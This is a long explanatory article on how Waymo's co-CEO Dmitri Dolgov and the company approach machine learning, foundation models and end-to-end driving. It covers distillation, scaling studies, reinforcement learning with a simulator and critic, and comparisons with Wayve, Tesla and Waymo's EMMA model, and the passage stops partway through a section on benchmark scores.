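# Dmitri Dolgov on machine learning, foundation models and end-to-end driving at Waymo

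## Who Dolgov is and how machine learning spread through the Waymo Driver

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs a ride-hailing service whose cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In March 2026 its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, that about 3,000 cars were giving half a million rides a week. Waymo calls its sensors, onboard computer and software together the Waymo Driver, to distinguish them from the car. Over Dolgov's career, machine learning (software that learns its behavior from data instead of following hand-written rules) has grown from one part of such systems to nearly all of their software. Engineers still disagree about how far this should go, and in particular about whether a single network that turns sensor data into driving decisions is enough.

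Dolgov grew up in the Soviet Union, studied physics and mathematics in Moscow, and finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan in February 2006, according to his curriculum vitae (2008). His dissertation, *Integrated Resource Allocation and Planning in Stochastic Multiagent Environments* (2006), concerns planning under uncertainty when several agents need the same scarce resources. He then joined Stanford's team for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for autonomous cars that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in a mock city on an abandoned air base. Stanford came second to Carnegie Mellon. In 2009 he was one of about a dozen people who started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016. He was chief technology officer when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2020, in the episode *Dmitri Dolgov*. Since 2021 he has run the company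 with Tekedra Mawakana, who co-signed Waymo's *Accelerating mission velocity* (2021) with him.

One equation from the thesis turns up again in recent Waymo papers, Dolgov said in June 2025 in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"*. It is the state-action value function, which in its usual form reads

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here s is the present situation and a is the action under consideration, such as pulling out around a parked van. The strategy π governs every later choice. The r terms are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q is the expected long-run reward from doing a now and following π afterwards. The equation defines a good decision, but it doesn't specify how to get s from raw sensor readings or how to predict what other people on the street will do. Learned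 models gradually took over both jobs.

### The driving task

At a 2021 conference run by the data company Scale, Dolgov compared the system's task to a human driver's. It has to locate itself, see its surroundings, work out what other road users intend and will do, decide how to drive, and then operate the vehicle. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) mentions a truck in traffic whose door slowly opens. Perception uses sensor readings to detect the truck and its moving door. Prediction adds that a person may climb down, and perhaps that a cyclist behind the truck will swerve. Planning then picks a trajectory (the car's path and timing over the next few seconds) that leaves room for both.

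The Driver uses three kinds of sensors because each degrades in different conditions. Cameras capture color and lettering but work less well in darkness and glare. Lidar, which fires laser pulses and measures their reflections, gives fine three-dimensional detail by day or night. Radar gives much less detail, but fog and heavy rain affect it far less. Dolgov told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the fifth-generation Driver has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars.

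In a modular system, the software has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers define the interfaces between them. The perception part might output a list of boxes, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist", and the later parts work from that list. An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a trajectory, and training can adjust the whole model together. As Dolgov pointed out on Cheeky Pint, such a model usually still has distinct parts. It counts as end-to-end because the error signal passes back through every layer.

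A little calculus makes the difference exact. Suppose the perception layers, with adjustable weights θ, turn sensor data into an intermediate result z. The planning layers turn z into a trajectory τ, and a loss L measures how bad τ is. End-to-end training adjusts θ according to

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂τ)(∂τ/∂z)(∂z/∂θ),

so the perception layers come to encode whatever helps the driving. In a modular system whose parts are trained separately, engineers fit θ to some other target, such as agreement with boxes that people have drawn by hand, and the chain stops at z. In an end-to-end model z is typically an embedding, a list of numbers whose meaning comes from training and not from an engineer's specification.

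Dolgov also stresses the difference between driver assistance and full autonomy. Unlike a driver-assistance system, a fully autonomous one cannot rely on a human to take over. Waymo operates at Level 4 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which means that its cars need no human driver but can drive only within an operating domain (the road types, weather and speeds for which the system has approval). Level 5 would remove that restriction. The Google team spent a couple of years on a freeway assistance product before turning to driverless cars around 2013. Dolgov told Fridman that the team had by then concluded that the two require fundamentally different engineering. At the Scale conference he explained the difference statistically. An assistance system can concentrate on common situations and leave rare ones to the human, which makes the problem far simpler. Without the human,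 performance in the rare cases becomes critical, although he added that a car built only around them would never leave the parking lot.

### Dolgov's history of the technology

Dolgov's contribution to the 2007 Stanford car was a hand-built planner for parking lots. It received the outline of the lot and a target position and heading, but no advance information about obstacles, so it had to find a way in and out as the sensors detected them. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), a conversation with the venture investor David George, Dolgov described the AI of those years as decision trees and classical computer vision with hand-engineered features. A hand-engineered feature is a measurement chosen by an engineer, such as the height of a cluster of lidar points, and a decision tree classifies objects through a series of yes-or-no questions about such measurements.

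In 2009 the Google team set out to drive 100,000 miles autonomously and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes without human intervention. Using the technology of that period, it met both goals in a little over a year and a half. Dolgov told Fridman that doing something once with a prototype is different from building a product whose performance engineers can measure and trust, and he does not treat the early results as evidence that the problem was nearly solved. One clean run over a route reveals very little about failures that occur once in a million miles.

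In Dolgov's account, the first large change came around 2012 with convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over an image and learn from labeled examples which patterns the filters should pick out, so engineers do not have to choose the features. One such network, AlexNet, had just beaten all rival approaches in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. The Google team used convolutional networks to detect and classify objects in camera, lidar and radar data. It also tried to use them beyond perception, with what Dolgov calls "interesting but limited success".

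His Scale talk suggests why. Recognizing an object such as a pedestrian doesn't depend on what else is on the street, but what that pedestrian does next may depend on the traffic light, an approaching bus and the people on the opposite curb. Prediction therefore needs the entire scene as input, and the number of possible combinations of these factors becomes enormous.

Transformers, the next advance, appeared in 2017 and soon dominated work on language. A transformer weighs each element of a sequence against the others and learns how much influence each should have. Dolgov told George that traffic also forms sequences, "not unlike sentences", with the positions and speeds of every car, cyclist and pedestrian from one moment to the next in place of words. Both kinds of sequence have local continuity, since a word must fit the words beside it and a car cannot jump ten meters in a tenth of a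 second. Both also depend on global context. The word "river" early in a sentence can settle what "bank" means near the end, and a red light far up the road can settle whether the car in front is about to stop. A model that considered only the last few positions of that car would predict that it would continue smoothly through the junction.

This explains why the same architecture could spread to several parts of the system. Continuing the sequence for other road users is behavior prediction, continuing it for the Waymo car is planning, and continuing it for everyone is simulation. On Cheeky Pint in 2026, Dolgov compared driving to a conversation in body language, in which each party's move changes what the others do. The comparison is loose in places because words come one at a time from a fixed vocabulary, while vehicles move continuously and all at once, so the architecture needs a good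 deal of adaptation. Dolgov concedes as much when he says metrics, training methods and data contributed more to the progress than architecture did.

Much of this was in place by 2021, before vision-language models were involved. In a post that August, Waymo said it used machine learning in every major part of the software, from perception and semantic understanding to behavior prediction and planning. As examples of learned local habits, it said the Driver varied its starting position for a turn from one intersection to another and climbed San Francisco's steep hills slightly slower, as residents often do. These are the company's own examples, given without measurements, but they show learned behavior in planning as well as perception.

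In his talk that year, Dolgov named VectorNet, a Waymo model for behavior prediction that represents the fixed and moving parts of a scene as a graph and learns how they interact. Training data for such a model is easy to get, because a recording already shows what each road user did next, and that serves as the label. Early perception models needed people to label objects by hand. Dolgov also said that imitation learning, in which a model copies human driving, was "very powerful, but it's not enough", because the model performs poorly in situations unlike its examples. He proposed supplementing it with structured representations, meaning explicit descriptions of the scene, and with practice in a simulator. He recommended both again in 2026, so this part of his position predates the current generation of models.

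The most recent step is the foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes in images and text and produces text. In August 2024 Dolgov told George that Waymo was concentrating on combining its own driving models with the general knowledge in VLMs. That knowledge can help in scenes that driving logs seldom contain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a company post of August 2026, gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, where a VLM can supply hints about what the gestures mean. The same post reports that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and weak in spatial awareness when used alone. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company now trains its own foundation model, which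 is too large for the car, and derives the onboard software from it.

### From the fourth generation to the fifth

Dolgov says the decisive change at Waymo came between the fourth and fifth generations of the Driver. The fourth, on Chrysler Pacifica minivans, opened to the public without human drivers in October 2020 in and around Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix. On Cheeky Pint, he described the complexity of that operating domain as medium to low. Waymo wanted to learn the whole process by going through it once, from building and evaluating a driver to running it around the clock with customers. The fourth generation's software contained many small machine-learning models. For the fifth, on the electric Jaguar I-PACE, Waymo gathered data across the United States, deployed in the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix, and made what Dolgov describes as a much bigger bet, with AI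 as "the backbone".

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the change in software design. Waymo replaced the sensors and the computer at the same time and trained on far more varied data, and Dolgov gives no figures that separate these effects. The "backbone" description is also retrospective. In 2021 both he and the company described the fifth-generation software part by part, with strong models in each. He says Waymo has kept improving the model since the jump, so the software now running on fifth-generation cars may differ a great deal from what they had at launch. Generation numbers follow the hardware more closely than the software. The sixth generation has new, cheaper sensors, but Dolgov says its software is "pretty much the same".

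### The case for modules, and Waymo's case against them

Modular design has advantages that matter most in a system where mistakes can kill. If a car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can read each part's output to find the cause. Perception may have reported an object that was not there, prediction may have wrongly forecast that a real pedestrian would step into the road, or the planner may have overreacted to a correct forecast. Engineers can also test each part alone against known answers and replace one without retraining the rest. Dolgov described a similar practice to Fridman in 2020, saying that Waymo evaluated individual components and models as well as the complete system in simulation. In its 2026 post, Waymo argued for consolidation but acknowledged that specialized modules were "agile" and that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions.

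The same post gives Waymo's reasons for preferring fewer and larger models. One reason is that with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and green lights, the connections multiply until the system becomes "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Another is that an engineer who decides what perception passes on also decides what it discards, and a planner cannot recover a detail that the list of boxes left out. Waymo would rather have the data determine what is relevant.

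The remaining reason is scaling, meaning that larger models improve predictably with more data and computation, as language models have. Dolgov reported the same pattern to George in 2024, but said that the data must cover the rare cases and that the model still has to fit on the car's computer. To make it fit, Waymo uses distillation, which trains a small, fast model to reproduce what a large one does. Dolgov said this works much better than training a small model directly. His dislike of "fragmented little pieces" goes back at least to the Scale talk, though there he was explaining how one core system could serve both taxis and trucks.

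None of this is a controlled comparison. In its post, Waymo cites its safety record, but that record is evidence about the complete Driver and cannot show how a modular rival would have performed with the same sensors and data. Any stronger claim also has to account for the fourth generation, which used many small models and still carried passengers around Chandler with no one at the wheel. The argument for consolidation is more persuasive as a claim about engineering work, because each new road type or climate means more modules to write, connect and repair. Even so, Waymo recommends several large, specialized models and a separate system to check their plans, because it regards a single opaque network as too hard to trust.

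## Dolgov's position: an end-to-end model with added structure

Dolgov thinks an end-to-end model is the right core for a self-driving system, but that a company has to add a lot to it before it can remove the human driver. In their August 2024 conversation, George asked him about rivals who let AI make every decision from end to end, and Dolgov replied, "It's that and then some." He said a team could combine an end-to-end model with a VLM, add closed-loop simulation (in which the virtual traffic reacts to the car) and have a great demonstration or driver-assistance product almost immediately, but that this was "not enough" for full autonomy. He said the hard problems lay in the remaining 0.0001%, where the weaknesses of generative models matter most. Those he mentioned were hallucination (plausible but false output), weak planning toward goals and weak spatial reasoning in three dimensions.

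By 2026 he was describing the additions more exactly, and in much the same way on each occasion. On Cheeky Pint in March, he said that Waymo's system is end-to-end and that, for full autonomy at scale, it is "augmented with all of this other stuff", meaning the structured representations, simulator, critic and real-time safety checks he had just described. In Sequoia Capital's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), a recording of a conference talk, one chapter is titled "End to End Plus Structure". Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov* uses the phrase "structure augmented end-to-end", but it is an automated summary of a talk he gave in 2026 at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, so the exact words may not be his.

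### The Waymo Foundation Model

Most of the technical detail comes from Waymo, not Dolgov. In its December 2025 post, the company describes the Waymo Foundation Model as two encoders that feed one decoder. An encoder turns raw input into embeddings, and a decoder turns embeddings into outputs such as trajectories.

The sensor fusion encoder, which is the fast part, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, semantic labels and embeddings. Dolgov explained on Cheeky Pint that each kind of sensor has its own encoder and that the results go into one joint estimate. The system doesn't build a separate picture of the street from each kind and then compare them, so a camera facing oncoming headlights still contributes whatever signal it has.

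The driving VLM is slower and works from camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and fine-tuned it on driving data and tasks. Waymo uses it to interpret rare scenes whose meaning isn't clear from their geometry, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane.

Both encoders feed the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces high-definition maps, generates trajectories for the car and outputs signals for checking those trajectories. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a slide deck by the head of the company's machine-learning platform, also lists text prompts and the vehicle's own history as inputs to the model, and written rationales as possible outputs.

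What makes this design "augmented" is the connection between the encoders and the decoder. In the notation of the previous section, the intermediate result z now has two parts, z = (e, o), where e is an embedding and o is a structured representation of objects, road layout and so on. End-to-end training still shapes e, while o stays readable to engineers and to other software. A common way to train for both is to minimize

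L = L_drive + λL_structure.

L_drive measures how bad the trajectory is, L_structure measures how far the listed objects and lanes are from the correct ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Waymo has not published the loss it uses. In principle, this arrangement avoids the main weakness that Waymo finds in modular systems, because a detail missing from the list of objects can still reach the decoder through e. However, engineers must still choose the categories in o and find correct labels for them.

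### Teachers, students and distillation

Waymo adapts the foundation model into three large "teacher" models. The driver teacher generates sequences of driving actions. The simulator teacher generates virtual worlds, including the behavior of other road users. The critic teacher analyzes driving and helps build evaluation datasets. All three start from one model because, in Dolgov's view, the tasks all require understanding how road users affect each other. Predicting whether a cyclist will swerve, simulating a cyclist who swerves and judging whether the car left enough room are closely related problems.

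The teachers are too large for routine use, so Waymo distills each one into a smaller student. The driver has to react in real time on the car's own computer, and Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that no real-time driving function requires the cloud. The simulator and critic run in the cloud but have to cover hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo says distillation is more effective because the onboard student has the same general structure as the foundation model.

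In the textbook form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimizing

D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(τ | x) log [p_T(τ | x) / p_S(τ | x)],

where x is the scene, the sum runs over possible trajectories τ, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to each. Suppose a cyclist comes up behind a parked van, and the log shows that she rode around it. A small model trained directly on the log learns only that this happened. A good teacher might give 70% to riding around, 25% to braking and 5% to mounting the sidewalk, and the student learns from all of these numbers. The teacher can also supply such targets for any number of simulated scenes that have no recorded outcome.

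Dolgov's own explanation, which he gave to George, is that bigger models have more capacity and generalize better, and that many older models were "severely undertrained". On Cheeky Pint he added that a better architecture or training recipe at the foundation stage improves everything downstream. Waymo goes further and says that distilled students follow "much better scaling laws". The claim is plausible because distillation has a long record elsewhere in machine learning, but neither Dolgov nor Waymo has published a comparison between a distilled driving model and one of the same size trained directly.

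### Waymo's measurements of scaling

Waymo has published evidence on whether larger driving models improve predictably. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 transformer models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The training data was 447,000 hours of driving, all by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history to predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once.

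At each step t, a model chooses a "motion token", a small displacement from a fixed vocabulary, for each road user m. The probability of a whole future, given the scene S, is

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ p(aₜᵐ | A_{<t}, S),

where A_{<t} stands for everyone's earlier moves. Road users therefore move independently within a single step but react to each other from one step to the next.

Prediction error fell as a power law in training computation, C. The optimal model size grows as C^0.63 and the optimal number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the optimal model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The optimal models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning. They also suggest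 that a model needs a lot of driving data to learn the unusual cases, because most driving is uneventful.

They then tested whether lower prediction error led to better driving. After a short fine-tuning to follow a route, each model drove through 30-second simulated scenarios. Ten times a second it generated 128 candidate trajectories, selected one that was typical of the set, with some preference for progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures decreased as training computation increased. Several earlier studies had found that open-loop scores, which compare a prediction with a recording, do little to predict closed-loop driving performance, but the models in those studies differed in many ways at once, while these differed only in scale.

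This supports Dolgov's statement that scaling laws apply to driving, but the evidence has limits. The failure count can include driving more slowly than the human, so it is not a crash rate. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of compute budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop results. Their curves also fit better with an added constant, which represents a floor that more computation would not remove. They suspect the floor comes partly from the small dataset and partly from the inputs, which were basic structured features (positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights) without sensor data. If they are right about the inputs, the result favors adding embeddings to the structure, as Waymo's current design does.

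The study did not test distillation, but if the best planner for a given compute budget is small, it may fit in the car without being distilled from a larger teacher. Baniodeh and colleagues list low onboard latency as an advantage of their small models. A huge teacher is probably needed more for interpreting sensor data and for the VLM's general knowledge than for planning.

### The argument for structure

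On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov based his case for structured representations on a chain of practical needs, beginning with the shortcoming of imitation he had described in 2021. Once an imitating model makes a small mistake, such as drifting toward the curb, it has few examples to copy, so its next action is likely to be worse.

Waymo's researchers had run into this years earlier. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that 30 million examples were not enough for complex driving, even though a perception system had already processed the input. To fix this, they distorted the recorded driving so that the car left the road or hit something, and penalized those outcomes in training. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports a test of imitation combined with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Trained on more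 than 100,000 miles of urban driving, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone in the most challenging scenarios, though imitation did well in easy ones. Both studies are small by current standards. The 2025 scaling results show that imitation keeps improving with more data and computation, but not that it would ever improve enough.

Dolgov's next step is therefore reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which he compared to the human feedback stage in training language models. This fine-tuning requires a simulator, where the model can make mistakes safely, and a reward, which the critic helps define.

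The state-action value function from Dolgov's thesis shows what this kind of training adds. The thesis deals with Markov decision processes, in which an action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. For such a process, the function from the previous section takes the form

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Q^π(s′, π(s′)),

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and π(s′) is the action that the strategy chooses there.

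Take a car stopped behind a parked van that hides part of the oncoming lane. It can pull out now, or creep forward for one step to get a better view. Let passing the van safely be worth 10 points, each step of delay cost 1 point and a conflict with an oncoming car cost 1,000, with γ = 0.9. Assume that there is a 2% chance of a hidden oncoming car, and that pulling out in front of one always causes a conflict. Then

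Q(s, pull out) = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −10.2.

If the car creeps forward first, it will know whether the lane is clear. With probability 0.98 it can then pass for 10 points. Otherwise it waits one more step and passes afterwards, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. So

Q(s, creep) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 8) ≈ 8.0,

and creeping is clearly better. A model that only imitates might learn the opposite, because drivers who pull out at once get away with it 98 times in 100.

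With these numbers, the preference switches when the chance of a hidden car falls below about 1 in 500. The right action depends on how often a rare event occurs, so a simulator that produced hidden cars ten times too often would train an overcautious driver. Dolgov told George that a simulator needs realistic sensor data and behavior, and also has to match the real world statistically, including the rate at which events occur. The example also depends on the figure of 1,000, which somebody had to choose. Waymo has not said whether the software in the car computes such values explicitly.

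Dolgov argues for adding structure because simulation for a purely end-to-end driver takes a lot of computation. Such a driver accepts only sensor data, so every simulated moment has to include images and laser returns for every sensor. Even at one megapixel each, the fifth-generation Driver's 29 cameras would need 29 million pixels per frame. By contrast, the models in the scaling study took in a whole scene as 673 tokens. Dolgov called running everything from pixels to trajectories "incredibly inefficient" for both training and evaluation.

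If the model also has an explicit list of objects, lanes and signs, much of the simulation can run at that level. Rewards are also easier to define. For example, checking that the car's outline doesn't overlap a pedestrian's is easier with a list of objects than with raw pixels. Separate software can use the same list to check a trajectory before the car follows it. Dolgov said these representations are known to be correct, in the sense that roads, signs and objects exist, and that they are "not sufficient, but they're not generality limiting" because the model keeps the learned embeddings alongside them.

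A simulation made of objects and lanes contains no sensor data, so it cannot exercise the part of the driver that reads embeddings from the sensors. Dolgov acknowledged this problem only briefly, saying "You need both." According to Waymo, the simulator can generate camera and lidar data from the structured scene when a test needs it. The efficiency argument would be weaker if generating sensor data required very little compute, but the arguments about rewards and safety checks would still hold.

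### The two learning loops

Waymo uses these models in two training loops. In the inner loop, the driver model drives in the simulator, the critic's scores serve as rewards and penalties, and reinforcement learning uses them to adjust the driver. This loop doesn't involve a real car, so it can run at very large scale.

The outer loop starts with logs of fully autonomous driving, which the critic searches for poor behavior, such as an unnecessary hard brake. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the same situation and trains the driver on them. The simulator tests the new version, the critic checks that the problem is gone, and Waymo releases the software only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's August 2026 post says that feedback from riders and communities also enters this loop, and that the critic examines millions of road miles each week and tens of billions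 of miles in simulation.

Waymo says it used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving for data but now has far more autonomous mileage, and that no amount of simulation or supervised testing can replace that mileage. One reason is that other people may respond differently to a car with nobody in it, and another is that a safety driver who takes over early hides what the system would have done next. Observing other road users also helps, though less. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that ten miles of such observation were worth two to three miles of demonstrated driving.

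The shared foundation model is a potential weakness of both loops. The driver and the critic are both derived from it, although Waymo argues that without a strong critic the driver would be "grading its own homework". If the foundation model represents some situation badly, the driver may handle it badly, the simulator may seldom generate it and the critic may not flag it. Real collisions, rider complaints and human review provide information from outside the loops, and Waymo says it combines several evaluation methods with expert judgment when deciding whether to deploy. It has not published how often those other methods find problems that the critic missed.

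### Is the system a hybrid?

This is only partly a hybrid of a learned driver and hand-written safety rules. In the August 2026 post, Waymo describes the onboard validation layer as a separate, "AI-based" system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) identifies the post's author as Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software.

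The validation layer therefore combines engineered checks with learned components. Some limits can be exact. A car traveling at 15 meters per second that can brake at 6 meters per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 meters to stop, and software can reject any plan that requires it to stop in less. Other checks depend on predictions, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the curb, and a learned component that makes them will sometimes be wrong. The layer can enforce a "hard" constraint whenever it detects a violation, but it may miss some violations.

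The value of the check also depends on how independent it is of the driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100,000 maneuvers and the layer misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 100 million maneuvers. But suppose half of the driver's errors occur because perception missed an object, and the layer relies on the same perception. The layer cannot catch those cases, so the rate rises to about once in 200,000. Waymo calls the layer independent, but said in December 2025 that the foundation model's structured representations and its decoder support this validation. The company hasn't explained how much perception the layer shares with the driver.

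Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He gave no figures, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favor a company with its head start. Waymo has not published how often the validation layer intervenes, how often it rejects a safe trajectory, or how the driver performs without it. It also has not compared its foundation model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the structured representations. An intervention rate alone would be hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean that the driver makes few mistakes or that the layer misses many of them.

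## The case for simpler end-to-end driving, and what EMMA showed

Wayve and Tesla are both betting that a self-driving system can work without much of this added structure. They argue mainly that this approach is easier to scale, because hand-built interfaces, detailed maps and extra sensors add expense and engineering work with every new vehicle and city, whereas a learned model improves as its data grows.

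### Wayve's case for one network

Alex Kendall founded Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, in 2017. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, he accepts that his competitors use deep learning in most of their components. He objects to the hand-designed interfaces, high-definition maps and large amount of hardware that surround those components.

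Kendall mainly argues that driving is a problem of generalization, because every trip includes something new. That day his car came across a road worker rolling out a kind of carpet at a pedestrian crossing, and it had to judge whether it could pass. No training set contains every such scene, so he wants a model that can reason about unfamiliar ones. He also has a commercial reason, since carmakers build about 90 million cars a year with many different sensor layouts, and Wayve cannot afford a separate network for each. Kendall says more than 99% of the cost and effort goes into one base model, which Wayve then adapts to each customer's car.

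Kendall is skeptical of companies that want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees". He thinks combining a rules-based system with a learned one often produces "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost. He doesn't name Waymo here, and the criticism fits Waymo's driver model poorly, because the model passes learned embeddings alongside the structured representation. It applies better to the onboard validation layer. If that layer estimates the scene less accurately than the driver model does, it will sometimes reject a good trajectory, and the combination could perform worse than the driver model alone.

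Kendall also thinks it is naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable in the strict sense, where an engineer can point to the one line of code that caused an outcome. He would rather study the system through data and by asking it questions in ordinary language. Wayve has tried the latter with Lingo, a model that both drives and answers questions.

As evidence that learning can produce careful driving, Kendall describes cars that creep forward at a turn until they can see around an obstruction, and that slow down in London fog. He credits this to training with a world model, a network that simulates how a scene will develop. The value calculation for the car behind the parked van also favored creeping forward, so a learned system can evidently pick up this behavior without a rule for it. Kendall gives no figures for how often such a system fails to behave this way.

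Waymo replied in its August 2026 post that it treats maps as one more input, like a memory of the street, which helps in poor visibility and lets the onboard computer focus on what has changed. Waymo also said that maps speed up validation, so that a service can be fully autonomous from its first public trip.

The two companies agree on more than this exchange suggests. Thirumalai told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and Kendall likewise says a developer cannot "just pump more data in" and hope that hallucinations disappear. He wants an architecture that supports a formal safety case, and he ranks better measurement and simulation among the main research needs. They still disagree about how much of the scene engineers should specify in advance.

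### Tesla's case for cameras and fleet data

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the company's reasons for end-to-end learning in a post on X in October 2025. He argued that human preferences are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from examples. A driver who meets a large puddle, for instance, has to weigh driving through it against briefly using an empty oncoming lane. In another of his examples, the car should wait for chickens that are crossing the road but go around geese that are just standing there. An interface that reports both as "bird, stationary" omits the information the planner needs to decide whether to wait or go around.

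This is a strong argument against a narrow modular interface, but Waymo's current design addresses it, because the embeddings can carry the difference between the chickens and the geese. Tesla's more distinctive advantages are its lower costs and its fleet. Customers' cars encounter rare events all over the world, and Tesla can collect examples without paying anyone to drive.

Andrej Karpathy, who led computer vision for Tesla's Autopilot until 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that Tesla had the more scalable strategy but that the outcome was still open. A year earlier he had said that Tesla had a software problem and Waymo a hardware problem, and that software problems are easier to fix. He also pointed out that Tesla uses expensive sensors during development to help train networks that later run on cameras alone. If Karpathy is right, Tesla could make a very large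 number of existing cars autonomous with a software update, while Waymo would still have to build and equip each car.

### How EMMA works

Waymo has itself built a driving model of the simple kind. For Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, the aim was to find out how far a VLM could get with almost no specialized machinery. They took Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small version of Google's model, and fine-tuned it to produce trajectories. The model has three inputs: video from cameras around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. In their notation,

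O_trajectory = G(T_intent, T_ego, V),

where G is the Gemini model, V is the video, and T_intent and T_ego are the command and the past positions, both written as text. The output is text too. The model generates it one token (a short piece of text) at a time, with probability

P(O | T, V) = ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | o_{<i}, T, V),

so that each token depends on the inputs and on the tokens before it.

In one example from the EMMA paper, the prompt gives the positions of a car that is speeding up from about 1 to 4 meters per second. The model predicts the car's path over the next five seconds as 25 pairs of numbers, the last of which puts it 31.83 meters ahead and 0.22 meters to one side. Special location tokens would have been shorter, but plain numbers let every task use the same language and reuse what Gemini learned in pretraining. The basic version needs no human labels and uses no lidar, radar or high-definition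 map.

Hwang and colleagues then added chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model generates intermediate steps along with its answer. EMMA describes the scene, lists the critical objects and their coordinates, describes what those objects are doing, and chooses one of 12 decisions such as "Keep speed, then brake." Together, these steps improved planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data. The decision alone improved it by 3.0% and the critical objects alone by 1.5%, while the scene description alone had no effect.

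The rationales probably improve the model's driving through training, where the extra targets push the network to encode the things that matter, rather than by making the model think before it plans. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when the model generated the trajectory before the rationale, and a trajectory cannot depend on text that the model has not yet generated. The training targets were also structured, since specialized perception and prediction models identified the critical objects and a simple rule derived the decision from the recorded drive. The result therefore gives some support to Dolgov's view that structure helps a learned model.

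The team also trained one model jointly on planning, 3D object detection and road layout. It did 5.5% better than single-task models on detection and 2.4% better on road layout. Planning improved by 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8%, so that gain may be zero.

### What the 2024 results were

Waymo compared EMMA mainly with improved versions of MotionLM and Wayformer, two of its earlier models, on an internal planning benchmark aligned with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. EMMA+ is the version that Waymo first trained on 24 million internal driving scenarios from about 203,000 hours of driving. The errors are distances in meters between the predicted and recorded paths.

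| Model | 1 second | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.696 |
| Wayformer | 0.046 | 0.252 | 0.628 |
| EMMA | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.681 |
| EMMA+ | 0.030 | 0.225 | 0.610 |
| EMMA+ with reasoning | 0.027 | 0.203 | 0.543 |

The best version of EMMA beat Wayformer by 13.5% at five seconds, but plain EMMA was behind Wayformer. The lead depended on the internal data and the reasoning, and the paper gives no result for a Wayformer with the same additional pretraining. But the older models had much cleaner inputs. They received maps and object positions that offboard software had worked out with lidar, using observations from both before and after the moment of prediction. It was impressive in 2024 that a camera model could come close without any of this.

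The second benchmark was nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes. Models get two seconds of history and predict the next three. Starting from Gemini's pretrained weights instead of random ones reduced EMMA's average error from 0.37 meters to 0.32. Training first on Waymo's internal data reduced it further, to 0.29 meters. Performance on that internal data was still improving when the team had used all of it.

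### Why these scores say little about safe driving

The same nuScenes comparison includes Ego-MLP, a small baseline network that Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses information about the car's own motion, such as its speed, but no camera images or lidar data. Even so, its average error of 0.35 meters was within three centimeters of EMMA's and lower than that of the version of EMMA that started from random weights.

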